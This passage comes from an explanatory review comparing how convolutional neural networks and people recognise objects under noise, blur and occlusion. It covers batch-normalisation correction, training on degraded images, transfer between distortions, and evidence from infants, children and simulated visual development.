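People kept 76% of their accuracy with the 6 × 6 grid. Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard CNNs rely mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, rather than on texture. The evidence against reliance on texture is weaker than the first row suggests, because this kind of smoothing left about half of the texture by their own measure. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern procedure kept 62% of its accuracy with the 6 × 6 grid, so the weakness again depends heavily on training.

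The experiments all indicate that standard CNNs depend on small-scale structure more than people do, whether the important features are textures or small parts. Noise and blur both damage small-scale structure, so this dependence is a plausible cause of the failures. The repainting experiment is the most direct evidence for this explanation, but the training in that experiment also exposed the network to far more varied images, which could have helped on its own.

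### Noise changes the size of a network's internal signals

Noise also changes the typical size of the numbers inside a network. The vertical-edge filter described earlier outputs zero over uniform grey. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 gives that output a standard deviation of 20 × √6, or about 49, because six of the filter's nine weights are not zero. Rectification then sets negative values to zero, so the average output over uniform grey rises from 0 to about 20, and pooling raises it further. Blur usually reduces the filter's output because it weakens edges.

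These shifts matter because many CNNs contain batch normalisation layers, which put the values in each feature map on a standard scale:

x̂ = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the feature map's mean and standard deviation, which the network stores during training. Suppose a feature map has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 on clean photographs, and noise raises these to 30 and 10. Normalising with the stored values then gives a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, instead of 0 and 1, so the weights in later layers no longer suit their inputs.

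In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) recalculated μ and σ from the damaged images without changing any weights. The correction needs no labels. They tested it on the 15 types of damage in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark.

| ResNet-50 accuracy | Stored values | Recalculated values |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 types of damage | 39.2% | 50.7% |
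| Noise | 26.7% | 41.6% |
| Blur | 35.1% | 44.3% |

The gains show that some useful features survive the damage, but the network fails to use them because their values are on the wrong scale. Measured against the network's 76.1% accuracy on clean images, the correction recovered about 30% of the accuracy lost to noise and 22% of that lost to blur. Schneider and colleagues' own results therefore suggest that shifts in mean and variance explain only part of the decline, rather than most of it as they say.

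*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, by Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), shows an even greater contrast between noise and blur. On CIFAR-10 images with moderate Gaussian noise, recalculating the batch normalization statistics raised a small ResNet's accuracy from 33% to 62%, while training on the noise gave 88%. With defocus blur, accuracy stayed at 83% after recalculation, compared with 92% after training on blur. For most networks, correcting only the first third of the layers helped more than correcting the middle or last third alone, as one would expect if noise enters through the early filters.

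Batch normalisation is not the root of the problem. Schneider and colleagues trained ResNet-50s without it, and these were slightly more robust than the ordinary version but less robust than the corrected one. The internal values probably still shift in such networks, but there are no stored averages to correct. Vision transformers usually calculate averages from the current image, yet the smallest one in the 2021 survey was no more robust than a large CNN.

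The correction also depends on knowing what the current damage looks like. It stopped helping when Schneider and colleagues mixed different types of damage, because no single mean and standard deviation suited them all. Blending the stored values with those of a single image still helped a little. The early visual system also adjusts its responses to the contrast of the current scene, so a similar adjustment might contribute to human robustness, though these experiments did not test that. The correction brought no gain for a large CNN first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, so extra training data may make it unnecessary.

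### Occluders add misleading evidence

With occlusion, the problem lies in how a network combines the visible parts of an object with everything else. Near its output, a ResNet averages each feature map over all positions in the image and then calculates the category scores as weighted sums of these averages. Apart from a constant, each score is therefore the average of the evidence at every position. If an occluder fills a share *h* of the positions, the score for category *c* is

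score(c) = (1 − h) · V(c) + h · O(c)

where V(c) is the average evidence for that category at the visible positions and O(c) is the average at the positions the occluder fills.

Suppose that the visible parts of a car provide evidence of 10 for "car" and 2 for "clock", while a round, patterned occluder provides 1 for "car" and 9 for "clock". When the occluder fills 60% of the positions, "clock" wins by 6.2 to 4.6, although the evidence from the visible parts has not changed. A plain grey box of the same size, which provides no evidence for either category, only dilutes the evidence from the car and leaves "car" ahead by 4 to 0.8.

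This explanation fits the contrast that Zhu and colleagues drew between real objects and plain masks, and the "clock" answers that Tousi and colleagues got for pictures covered with circles. It remains a conjecture because neither experiment measured the evidence at each position.

The closest measurement comes from the cue-conflict pictures. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that a ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the textured background faded in from white, and varied linearly with the size of the cue when the background was masked. Both results are expected if the network adds up evidence across the image. The pictures contained no occluders, however, so applying the results to occlusion is an inference.

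The formula also simplifies what happens before the final average. Each position in a late feature map depends on a large region of the image, so an occluder can alter the evidence at positions where the object is still visible. Thin branches or fence wires could affect nearly every position this way. The tile experiment shows that the arrangement of small patches matters too. When Burgert and colleagues shuffled the tiles, accuracy fell more than it should have for a network that only added up evidence from tiny patches, though the new edges between tiles may account for some of the loss.

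To explain away an occluder, a network would have to give less weight to the positions the occluder fills. The final average in a ResNet cannot do this, because it weights every position equally in every image. A vision transformer's attention can do so in a single forward pass, so discounting an occluder does not, in principle, require feedback.

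## Training experiments that add degraded images

Standard CNNs may fail on degraded images only because they learned from clear ones. Researchers can test this by keeping a network's architecture the same and adding noisy, blurred or partly covered pictures to its training set. If a feedforward network then matches people, its lack of feedback connections can't have caused its earlier failures. But people also recognise objects through distortions they have never seen, so a good model of human vision should handle kinds of distortion that were missing from its training.

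### Networks trained on one kind of damage

In the second part of their 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on photographs from their 16 everyday categories. They trained nine of the networks on a single kind of image each: colour photographs, greyscale photographs or photographs with one of seven distortions, whose strength varied from picture to picture. They trained a tenth network on every kind of image except uniform noise, and an eleventh on every kind except salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white.

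The table gives accuracy at an intermediate strength of each distortion. Chance is 6.25%.

| Trained on | Clear colour photographs | Blur | Uniform noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear colour photographs | 96.7% | 21.1% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Blur | 86.1% | 92.6% | 7.3% | 6.2% |
| Uniform noise | 8.1% | 20.6% | 80.3% | 6.2% |
| All but uniform noise | 95.5% | 91.4% | 11.0% | 78.6% |
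| All but salt-and-pepper noise | 95.9% | 90.7% | 71.5% | 13.6% |
| People, for comparison | 88.5% | 49.8% | 45.6% | not tested |

The specialised networks beat people by a wide margin on the distortions they were trained on. A feedforward CNN can therefore recognise objects in heavy noise or blur if it has been trained on the same kind of distortion. The size of the networks' lead is less certain because, as Jang and colleagues point out, these networks too had been trained on the test photographs.

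Training on one kind of noise did not help with the other. The network trained on uniform noise was at chance on salt-and-pepper noise, although the two look much alike to people. Even the networks trained on everything except one of these kinds of noise scored only 11.0% and 13.6% on the kind left out.

The uniform-noise network also did badly on clear colour photographs. Geirhos and colleagues had turned all its training pictures grey and cut their contrast to 30% before adding the noise. The lack of colour and full contrast in training might explain some of the failures to generalise, but it can't explain the 11.0% and 13.6% results, because those two networks had also trained on clear photographs and recognised more than 95% of them.

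Another nine networks were each trained on uniform noise and one other kind of image. They did better on a few distortions that were not in their training data, but they were also trained for twice as long. Doubling the training time on uniform noise alone raised accuracy on that noise from 80.3% to 89.8%, so the extra time may account for much of the improvement.

Training did not make the networks' mistakes fully match people's either. Caglar and colleagues found asymmetric confusions in 50% of category pairs for networks trained on a single distortion and 58% for networks trained on mixtures of noise, compared with 71% for people. Some of the difference may arise because these networks were more accurate than people, and an observer who makes fewer mistakes will have more pairs with no confusions.

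### Mixing noisy and clear photographs

Jang and colleagues took a VGG-19 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained it further on 20,800 greyscale pictures from the 16 categories in their experiment. When all the pictures had the same strong noise, the network got better at noisy images but worse at clear ones. Mixing noisy and clear pictures solved this problem, and worked best when the noisy pictures had an SSNR of 0.2. At 0.1 the task became too hard and the network learned less.

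Degrading a small share of the training images can be enough to improve a network's accuracy on degraded images. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports that a network trained only on clear images classified about 20% of strongly blurred ones correctly. Blurring 10% to 20% of the training images raised this to more than 80%.

For their main comparison with people, Jang and colleagues trained VGG-19 on clear pictures and pictures with independent or correlated noise, at SSNRs from 0.2 to 0.99. On photographs not used in training, the network needed less signal than any of the 20 people to reach 50% accuracy, in both kinds of noise.

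A network can be more accurate than people without processing images as they do, so the researchers also tested whether the same pictures were hard for both. Another 20 people watched each of 800 pictures emerge slowly from independent noise. The SSNR rose by 0.025 every 400 ms until the person pressed a key and named the category, and people earned more for correct answers at lower SSNRs. They were right 90.3% of the time. A picture's human threshold was the average SSNR at which people recognised it, and the researchers calculated a corresponding threshold for each network.

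| Compared with human thresholds | Correlation across pictures |
|---|---|
| VGG-19 with extra training on clear pictures | 0.24 |
| VGG-19 with noise training | 0.53 |
| One half of the participants with the other half | 0.94 |

Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation explained. The network accounts for about 6% of the variation in people's thresholds without noise training and about 28% with it, while one group of people accounts for about 88% of the variation in another group's thresholds. Noise training therefore made the network's difficulties much more like people's but left most of the variation unexplained.

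After each answer, people painted over the parts of the picture they had used. The researchers compared these areas with the pixels that contributed most to each network's decision. Both networks matched people well when there was little noise, but only the noise-trained one did so in heavy noise. Thompson notes that several researchers question the methods for finding a network's important pixels, although she thinks the overlap between those pixels and people's choices is indirect evidence for the methods.

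### Changes inside the network and a comparison with the brain

Jang and colleagues compared each layer's response to a clear picture with its response to the same picture in noise to find which layers the noise training had affected. They recorded the SSNR at which the two responses reached a correlation of 0.5. A layer is less sensitive to noise if this threshold is lower.

In the standard VGG-19, the threshold rose from layer to layer, so each layer made the effect of the noise slightly worse. In the trained network, it fell steadily for independent noise and stayed almost level for correlated noise. Training hardly changed the filters in the first layer, and the two networks had similar thresholds over the first few layers. The trained network evidently removed noise gradually rather than with a single filter at its input. It probably did this by combining signals over larger and larger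 areas, which works well for independent noise but poorly for correlated noise.

The researchers then compared both networks with the human brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks activity through changes in blood oxygen. Eight people viewed 16 object pictures, each shown clear, with independent noise and with correlated noise. The noisy versions had an SSNR of 0.4. For every pair among the 48 images, the researchers measured how similar the activity patterns were in each visual area. They did the same for each layer of the networks and then correlated the two sets of similarities. This method, called representational similarity analysis, can compare a brain area with a network layer without matching individual neurons to units.

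In the first three layers, the two versions of VGG-19 matched the brain about equally well. From the fourth layer on, the noise-trained version matched better, in both early areas such as V1 and areas that respond to whole objects. Correlated noise also disturbed activity in V1 to V4 more than independent noise did, just as it reduced people's accuracy more.

The scans are strong evidence that training on noise makes a network's internal responses more human-like, but they provide little evidence about feedback. Each picture flashed on and off for four seconds, and fMRI blends activity over several seconds, so the measured patterns include any effects of feedback in the brain. A feedforward network can produce similar patterns without using the same process.

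### Blur as part of a normal visual diet

People see blur more often than noise such as television static, because only the centre of the retina has high resolution and objects nearer or farther away than the point of focus look blurred. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong trained eight CNN designs from scratch on greyscale ImageNet photographs with no blur, weak blur or strong blur.

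| Width of blur, in pixels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-blur training | 69.4% | 21.3% | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% | none |
| Strong-blur training | 20% | 20% | 20% | none | 20% | none | 20% |

The weak schedule is based on measurements of people's eyes and surroundings during everyday tasks, such as making a sandwich or walking outdoors. Jang and Tong used these measurements to estimate how blurred an object usually is just before a person looks directly at it. The strong schedule more roughly imitates how resolution declines away from the centre of gaze.

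Training on strongly blurred images moved the networks' preferences towards coarser detail and made them rely more on shape. When pictures combined one object's shape with another's texture, these networks classified them by shape more than 60% of the time. Weak blur produced only a small shift towards shape.

Blur training also helped networks recognize images with kinds of damage that were not in their training data. It improved accuracy on 14 of the 19 kinds of damage in an extended version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, including every type of pixel noise. Strong blur training did not help with reduced contrast, fog, frost or snow. On the 17 sets of altered images from the 2021 survey, blur training made networks more accurate and their errors more similar to people's.

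Jang and Tong compared the networks with recordings from people and monkeys. The human data were fMRI responses from ten people who viewed clear, blurred and sharpened pictures. Across all the pictures combined, blur-trained networks matched these responses better than standard networks did, in V1 to V4 and in higher object areas. Some of the gain came from sharpened pictures that contained only fine detail. Standard networks could easily distinguish these pictures, but the early visual areas and the blur-trained networks responded to many of them in similar ways.

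Results were more mixed for the monkey data, which came from individual neurons recorded while the animals viewed clear images. Networks trained on strong blur predicted activity better than standard networks did in V1 and V2, but not in V4 or IT. Blur training may bring only the early stages of a network closer to the brain. It's also possible that a difference in IT would appear only when monkeys view degraded images.

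One of the eight designs, CORnet-S, has recurrent connections within its layers. Jang and Tong compared it with a shallower feedforward network and with a deeper one that performed as many processing steps as CORnet-S. Blur training helped CORnet-S and the deeper network about equally, and helped both more than the shallower one. In this test, the number of processing steps mattered, but recurrence had no advantage over adding layers. This fits van Bergen and Kriegeskorte's argument that a recurrent network can be unrolled into a deeper feedforward network that does the same work.

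The largest gains came from the less realistic schedule, in which four-fifths of the images were blurred all over, whereas a person can look straight at an object and see it sharply. To imitate human vision more closely, Jang and Tong trained AlexNet on a mixture of clear images and images that were sharp in the centre and increasingly blurred towards the edges. This network also became more robust and relied more on shape, but they treat the result as exploratory.

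### Learning from natural and artificial occluders

Training pictures can also include occluders, and the choice of occluder matters. Coggan and Tong showed 30 people 752 greyscale pictures from eight categories for 100 ms each, followed by a mask. In most of the pictures, black or white shapes hid part of the object, leaving 10% to 80% of it visible. Eight types of shape were computer-generated, and one came from photographs of real objects.

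Four copies of CORnet-S were trained on ImageNet, one on ordinary photographs and the other three on photographs with a different kind of occluder added: plain computer-generated shapes, plain shapes cut from photographs of objects, or whole objects cut from photographs with their texture intact. Training with any of the three kinds of occluder raised accuracy on the test pictures.

The researchers measured how human-like each network was by checking whether the same occlusion conditions were hard for it and for people. Training on images occluded by computer-generated shapes did not reliably increase this similarity. Natural shapes increased it, and natural shapes with natural texture increased it further. The best network explained only half of the variation that any model could be expected to explain, despite its recurrent connections.

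Coggan and Tong acknowledge that some training occluders resembled the test occluders more than others did, and that this resemblance strongly predicted the networks' accuracy. It could also affect the measure of human-likeness, because a network trained on bars and dots will do unusually well on bars and dots, which makes its pattern of scores less like a person's. This objection applies less to the network trained with textured natural objects as occluders, since the test contained only plain black and white occluders.

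In *Naturalistic dataset augmentation and self-supervised learning lead to more human-like recognition*, Coggan and Tong (2024) also measured whether networks and people failed on the same individual pictures. Training with artificial occluders improved this agreement but made the networks' pattern across conditions less human-like, while training with natural occluders improved both measures. Networks that learned without category labels were at least as human-like as those that learned with them. This makes the results easier to apply to people, who rarely hear the names of the partly hidden objects they see.

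*Exposure to naturalistic occlusion promotes generalized, human-like robustness in deep neural networks* extends the comparison to transformers, again with 30 participants. Networks trained with artificial shapes as occluders remained vulnerable to natural occluders and behaved less like people than networks trained with natural ones. Practice with partial views alone should not produce this difference, because both kinds of occluder leave only part of the object visible. The paper proposes that people become robust by learning to separate natural objects from one another, not just by learning to recognise objects from partial views.

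This is good evidence that partial views are not enough. However, "disentangling" could mean that a network represents the hidden object and the occluder separately, or that it learns to give less weight to patches of unrelated texture because they are poor evidence for any category. The second ability would be enough to raise accuracy, and these comparisons do not distinguish it from the first.

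### Why studies disagree about transfer

Geirhos and colleagues (2018) found almost no transfer from one kind of noise to another, while Jang and Tong found that training on blur helped with most kinds of damage. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) continued training a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise added to half of its pictures. Its accuracy on damage other than noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, with almost no loss on clear images. Rusak and colleagues argue that the 2018 study missed such transfer partly because its noise was far stronger.

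In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested transfer under much harsher noise than the later studies that used Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, their uniform noise with a width of 0.35 has a standard deviation of 0.35/√3, or about 0.20. The pictures had only 30% of their original contrast, so this is equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.20/0.3, or about 0.67, on a full-contrast picture. The strongest Gaussian noise in the benchmark has a standard deviation of 0.38.

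Differences in noise severity probably explain much of the disagreement about whether training on blur helps networks recognise objects in noise. The 2018 network trained on blur scored 7.3% in uniform noise, barely above the 6.2% of the network trained on clear photographs. Jang and Tong tested their networks in milder noise, in which even a standard CNN recognises some objects, so an improvement was easier to detect. However, people were right 45.6% of the time in the harsher test, so the networks' failure there reflects a real difference from human vision.

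A difference in noise strength does not explain the disagreement about salt-and-pepper noise. Jang and colleagues found that training VGG-19 on clear pictures and Gaussian noise improved its accuracy on salt-and-pepper images made with the 2018 method. At their training SSNR of 0.2, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 × 1/6, or about 0.13, on a picture with 20% of its contrast. That is again equivalent to about 0.67 at full contrast, which is as strong as the noise in the 2018 test.

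The two studies also trained their networks from different starting points. Jang and colleagues adjusted a network that had already learned useful features from clear photographs in a thousand categories. The 2018 networks started from random weights, so they may have learned features that suited one exact pattern of noise. This explanation fits the results of Rusak and colleagues, who also began with a trained network. Their network was a ResNet-50, as in the work of Geirhos and colleagues, so the architecture is a less likely cause. But nobody has changed the starting point, the type of noise and the share of clear pictures one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain.

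The studies also set different standards for success. Geirhos and colleagues asked whether a network came close to one that had trained on the test distortion, while the later studies asked only whether it did better than a standard network. The gain that Rusak and colleagues found recovers about 14% of the accuracy that the standard ResNet-50 lost on those kinds of damage, which is much too little to match people.

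The most direct comparison is in *Better Models Through Worse Images*, by Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026). They trained AlexNet and VGG-19 on the same 16 categories with blur, Gaussian noise, uniform noise or simulated snow, fog and rain, and compared the networks with groups of 20 people. Blur training gave the broadest benefit, improving recognition in both blur and noise. Noise training helped greatly with noise and only modestly with blur, but it produced the closest match to people's thresholds.

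This one-sided transfer is puzzling because noise and blur both hide fine detail, so a network that learns to rely on coarse shape under either one should cope better with the other. The weak transfer from noise to blur suggests that networks trained on noise learn something more specific, such as how to average away random variation, which doesn't help when an image is smooth and has little fine detail.

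### Can experience explain robustness to unfamiliar distortions?

Geirhos and colleagues doubt that experience alone explains how people cope with degraded images. For example, they say someone who has never been in a shower of confetti can still recognise objects at a carnival parade. Possible distortions are unlimited, so nobody could train on all of them. They conclude that human vision has some very general way of coping with damaged images, which their networks lacked.

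The evidence of transfer weakens this argument but does not refute it. Someone who has never seen confetti has still seen snow, falling leaves and dirty windows. If practice with a few common kinds of damage carries over to many others, people can handle a new distortion using only skills they already have. Blur is a plausible source of such practice because it is always present in peripheral vision.

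The amount of practice is also plausible for a person. Jang and Tong's networks were trained on about 1.3 million photographs, 70 times each, or roughly 90 million views. A person who moves their eyes three times a second gets that many views in about a year and a half of waking life, although of far fewer different objects.

Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, looked for this kind of learning in adults. Twenty people practised recognising objects in Gaussian noise for about four hours, seeing a new picture on each of 800 trials. Afterwards they needed less signal to recognise pictures they had never seen.

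In a second experiment, 32 people practised on 400 pictures of either animals or inanimate objects. Each group improved only on the kind of object it had practised with. They had learned how particular objects look in noise rather than how to ignore noise in general. The evidence was weaker for the group that practised on inanimate objects, because its improvement did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the two kinds.

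Standard CNNs trained on the same pictures improved on both kinds of object, though more on the kind they had practised. Jang and Tong then repeated the training with networks that had first practised on all 16 categories in moderate noise, until they were as accurate in noise as people had been at the start. These networks also improved mainly on the practised kind. Jang and Tong infer that people had already become generally robust through everyday encounters with rain, snow and other poor conditions.

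The experiment is consistent with this account, but also with the possibility that people are born with circuits that reduce noise. People born with such circuits would also arrive at the laboratory with good general robustness and would only have to learn about the specific objects. The earlier practice gave the networks human-level robustness, but the experiment doesn't show how people reached that level.

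Results from training on simulated weather are hard to reconcile with the idea that everyday experience makes human vision robust. Parde and colleagues found that networks trained on simulated snow, fog and rain were much less robust than networks trained on artificial noise. They attribute the difference to severity, because training on milder noise gave similarly weak results. People rarely see anything as degraded as the noise that worked best, so if human vision learned in the same way as these networks, ordinary bad weather would not fully explain how well people see through heavy static. Jang and colleagues found that the benefits of training on artificial noise transferred to 102 photographs of vehicles in real bad weather, but people would need the benefits to transfer from weather to noise.

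Thompson argues that human vision probably has further inductive biases, built-in tendencies to learn some things more readily than others, that current networks lack. These biases could come from the retina, the early visual cortex or the way the brain learns, and need not involve feedback. With them, a brain might gain far more general robustness from seeing mild blur and bad weather than a CNN does. Thompson also notes that Jang and colleagues used only two kinds of noise in training, too few to settle how people generalise.

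## Evidence from infants, children and simulated visual development

Most of the training experiments mixed clear and damaged images throughout. A baby's vision, by contrast, starts out poor and slowly improves. Some researchers think this order helps make human vision robust, because early blur may teach the brain to use large-scale structure before fine detail becomes available.

### What newborns see

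A newborn's acuity is roughly 20/400, meaning the baby can see at 20 feet the detail that an adult with normal sight can see at 400 feet. Jang and Tong (2021) list several causes of this low acuity in *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence of blurry to clear*, including poor focusing, an immature fovea (the part of the retina with the sharpest vision) and unfinished connections between the eye and the brain. Acuity approaches adult levels within the first year and keeps improving for some years.

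Babies also have trouble seeing faint patterns. At three months they need about 50 times as much contrast as adults to see a pattern, according to *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*. Sensitivity to contrast may not reach adult levels until between the ages of 8 and 19. Colour vision is also poor in the first few months, but by four to six months babies can tell hues apart much as adults do.

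### Cataract surgery and the case for early blur

Some babies are born with cataracts, cloudy lenses that keep them from seeing patterns. After surgeons remove the cataracts, artificial lenses quickly give them fairly sharp vision. Yet even people treated between 2 and 12 months of age often have lasting trouble recognising faces. They can see when a single feature changes, but often miss a change in how the features are arranged.

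The usual explanation is that the brain must see patterns during a critical period early in life. *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity* (Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues, 2018) proposed instead that these patients' vision was too sharp when they first began to see. It argued that low acuity makes the brain combine information over larger areas, and that patients who skip that stage never fully learn to do so.

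The National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018) describes a test of this idea using a CNN trained to recognise faces. One training schedule went from blurred to clear images, another went from clear to blurred, and a third used only clear images. Blurred images made the network's early filters respond to larger areas, and the filters stayed that way when clear images followed. The blurred-to-clear network did best, and the network trained only on clear images did worst.

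Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, call this method flawed. A test with blurred faces favours any network trained on them. The clear-to-blurred schedule controls for this by using the same images in the opposite order, but networks often do best on what they saw last. The network trained on that schedule was good at blurred faces and poor at clear ones, as one would expect if the most recent images mattered most.

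The patients can't settle the question either. Before surgery they missed both the normal period of blurry vision and nearly all experience of patterns, so either loss could explain their difficulties. Their known difficulties are also with faces and other large patterns, not with objects in noise or behind occluders.

*Intact high-level visual functions in congenital rod-monochromacy* tested people who have relied on rods, the retinal cells for dim light, since birth and whose acuity has stayed low. They did about as well on tasks such as reading and recognising faces as normally sighted people tested in dim light. High-level vision can therefore develop without sharp input, but the comparison doesn't show that early blur improves it.

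### Does the order matter, or only the blur?

Jang and Tong repeated the blurred-to-clear experiment with objects as well as faces. They trained one AlexNet on the faces of 395 celebrities and another on the thousand ImageNet categories, reducing the blur in steps from 8 pixels to none. After training, the face network could still recognise blurred faces, but the object network could no longer recognise blurred objects. At each stage of training, the object network did well mainly at the most recent level of blur.

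The face network stayed tuned to coarse detail, while the object network shifted towards finer detail at every stage. The researchers suggest that the object network overwrote its earlier learning because fine detail helps with recognising objects, whereas coarse structure is enough to tell faces apart. Training on only dogs or only birds also failed to preserve robustness to blur. Jang and Tong conclude that blurry vision in infancy can't by itself explain how adults recognise blurred objects.

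Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck found the same forgetting in another CNN, MobileNet (*Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, 2021). They trained it on very blurred ImageNet photographs for 100 rounds, then switched to sharper ones, and its accuracy on the very blurred photographs immediately fell to 0%. When they kept some of the blurred photographs in every later stage, the network finished with 32% accuracy on them. Its accuracy on clear photographs was 51%, compared with 60% for a network trained only on clear ones.

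In an easier test with ten categories, the network that kept training on blurred images was about ten percentage points more accurate than 28 people on the most blurred images. But half of its training images were still blurred in the final stage. Avberšek and colleagues did not train a network on that mixture from the beginning, so their results show that the blur has to continue but not whether starting with it helps.

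Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, came closer to testing this. They trained a ResNet-18 on the small CIFAR-10 photographs for 200 rounds. Their schedule used only blurred images for the first 40 rounds, then mostly clear images with some blurred ones. The table gives error rates, so lower is better. The damaged images cover 15 types of damage, which don't include the Gaussian blur used in training.

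| Training schedule | Error on damaged images | Error on clear images |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images only | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| Blurred to clear, with some blur kept | 17.6% | 6.6% |
| Blurred to clear, with no blur kept | 23.5% | 20.2% |
| One-fifth of images blurred throughout | 18.0% | 6.2% |
| Clear to blurred | 36.0% | 15.0% |

Raj and Gandhi credit the early period of blur for their schedule's advantage, but the fourth row suggests that order made little difference. Blurring one-fifth of the images throughout training gave an error on damaged images only 0.4 points higher. In another of their experiments, the same network and schedule had an error of 18.8% instead of 17.6%, a bigger difference than the one they attribute to order. Their schedule also blurred more images, about 36% of all those the network saw in training, by its published proportions.

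The clear-to-blurred result isn't a fair test of training order, because 160 of that network's 200 training rounds used the strongest blur. The third row is also hard to interpret. Raj and Gandhi attribute its high error to forgetting, but forgetting blurred images doesn't explain why a network would do so badly on clear images after 180 rounds of training on them alone.

### Children's recognition of distorted images

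If human robustness comes from seeing an enormous number of images, young children should be much less robust than adults. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann tested this in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2023) with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Each participant did one experiment, which used either salt-and-pepper noise, eidolons (distortions that make an image seem to melt) or pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture.

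The noise affected up to 35% of the pixels. Each picture appeared for 300 ms, followed by a mask. The children then pointed to one of 16 icons on a sheet of paper, with no time limit, and an experimenter entered the answer. To keep the children interested, the researchers made the task a game about training a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide.

Accuracy rose with age, mostly between the youngest group (ages 4 to 6) and the next (7 to 9). But the youngest children were also less accurate on undistorted pictures, and relative to that baseline they lost about as much accuracy as adults did under noise and only slightly more under eidolon distortions. The youngest children also recognised distorted images better than VGG-19 and ResNeXt, two CNNs trained only on ImageNet.

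The youngest children's lower accuracy came mainly from certain categories. They recognised 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but did nearly as well as adults on aeroplanes. When noise or eidolons made recognition harder, children and adults tended to fail on the same pictures. Average error consistency between age groups was 0.36 on noisy images, compared with 0.13 between people and networks. Every age group classified pictures with conflicting shape and texture mainly by shape.

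The comparison with networks somewhat favours people, because the researchers used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. Each experiment also had only three adults, so small differences between children and adults could have gone unnoticed.

Other visual skills develop later. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* tested children with pictures reduced to patches of black and white. Children aged 4 and 5 could often find parts of an object with clear outlines. When the outlines were broken or hidden, they often chose a shape that looked right but was in the wrong place, such as a hat-like patch far from the head. A five-year-old who is robust to noise may therefore still be unable to organise some ambiguous images as an adult does.

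### How much has a child seen?

Huber and colleagues also estimated how many images a child has seen. The eyes take in most detail during fixations, the brief pauses between eye movements, and children aged 4 to 6 make about 2.6 of these per second. Successive fixations often show nearly the same scene, so the researchers also considered slower rates. The table applies these rates to a five-year-old who has been awake an average of 12 hours a day.

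| If a new image arrives every | Images seen by age five |
|---|---|
| fixation | about 200 million |
| second | 79 million |
| 8 seconds | 10 million |
| minute | 1.3 million |

A network's experience can also be counted as the number of different photographs in its training set or as the total number it processed, including repeats. ResNeXt and VGG-19 processed about as many images in total as a child of 4 to 6 has seen, if the child's images are counted at the two fastest rates, yet the networks were less robust. A much larger network called SWAG was about as accurate on distorted images as teenagers aged 13 to 15, but it had processed 7.2 billion images, while the teenagers had seen only 779 million even if every fixation is counted.

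BiT-M, a network trained on 14 million different photographs, is an exception. It was about as robust as a child of six or seven, who would have seen roughly the same number of images, counting one every eight seconds. But the network was trained on each photograph many times, so its total including repeats was far higher.

These results are evidence against quantity of input alone as the explanation, because children become robust with less input than the most robust networks needed. The lack of much improvement after early childhood is weaker evidence, because the gain expected from additional images would be hard to detect in this experiment. A teenager has seen perhaps four times as many images as a five-year-old, and in the 2021 survey a ResNet-50 gained 12 points from about 700 times as many images, or roughly 2.5 points per fourfold increase.

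Experience could still explain the difference if children's experience is better suited to the task. Children see objects move, come in and out of focus and pass through peripheral vision, and they can touch them. A network trained mostly on clear web photographs gets little of this. Huber and colleagues suggest this explanation, but also that built-in tendencies may make children's learning more efficient and that the brain may create extra training images in dreams. They note that four-year-olds are already quite old in developmental terms, so the study can't show how robustness first arises.

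### A simulated visual upbringing

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested whether better-suited experience could replace a larger training set. They combined decades of measurements of human vision, from birth to age 25, into a schedule for altering training images. It simulates three kinds of development:

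- For acuity, they blur each image. On a picture 224 pixels wide, their formula gives a blur of about 6 pixels at a newborn's 20/400 and 0.3 pixels at an adult's 20/20.
- For contrast sensitivity, they split the image into waves and delete those below a threshold, which falls with age. In their main version, the threshold at birth is one ten-thousandth of the power of the image's strongest wave.
- For colour, they blend a grey copy of the image with the original and increase the share of the original with age.

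The main comparison used ResNet-50. In one version of the schedule, each of the first 150 rounds of training stood for two months of life, and the other 150 used adult settings. As blur increased, the accuracy of the network trained this way fell about as gradually as people's did. Under strong noise, blur or simulated weather, it was about twice as accurate as a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way. Both networks also received some randomly blurred images throughout training, so the gain didn't come simply from having seen blur.

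The schedule also made the network rely more on shape. When shape and texture conflicted, it chose shape 83% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary network, but its accuracy on clear images was 4.3 percentage points lower. A version with a slower schedule chose shape 90% of the time, which is within the human range. It also found 36% of large shapes hidden in the layout of a scene, compared with 9% for the ordinary network, so its preference for shape wasn't limited to the conflict pictures.

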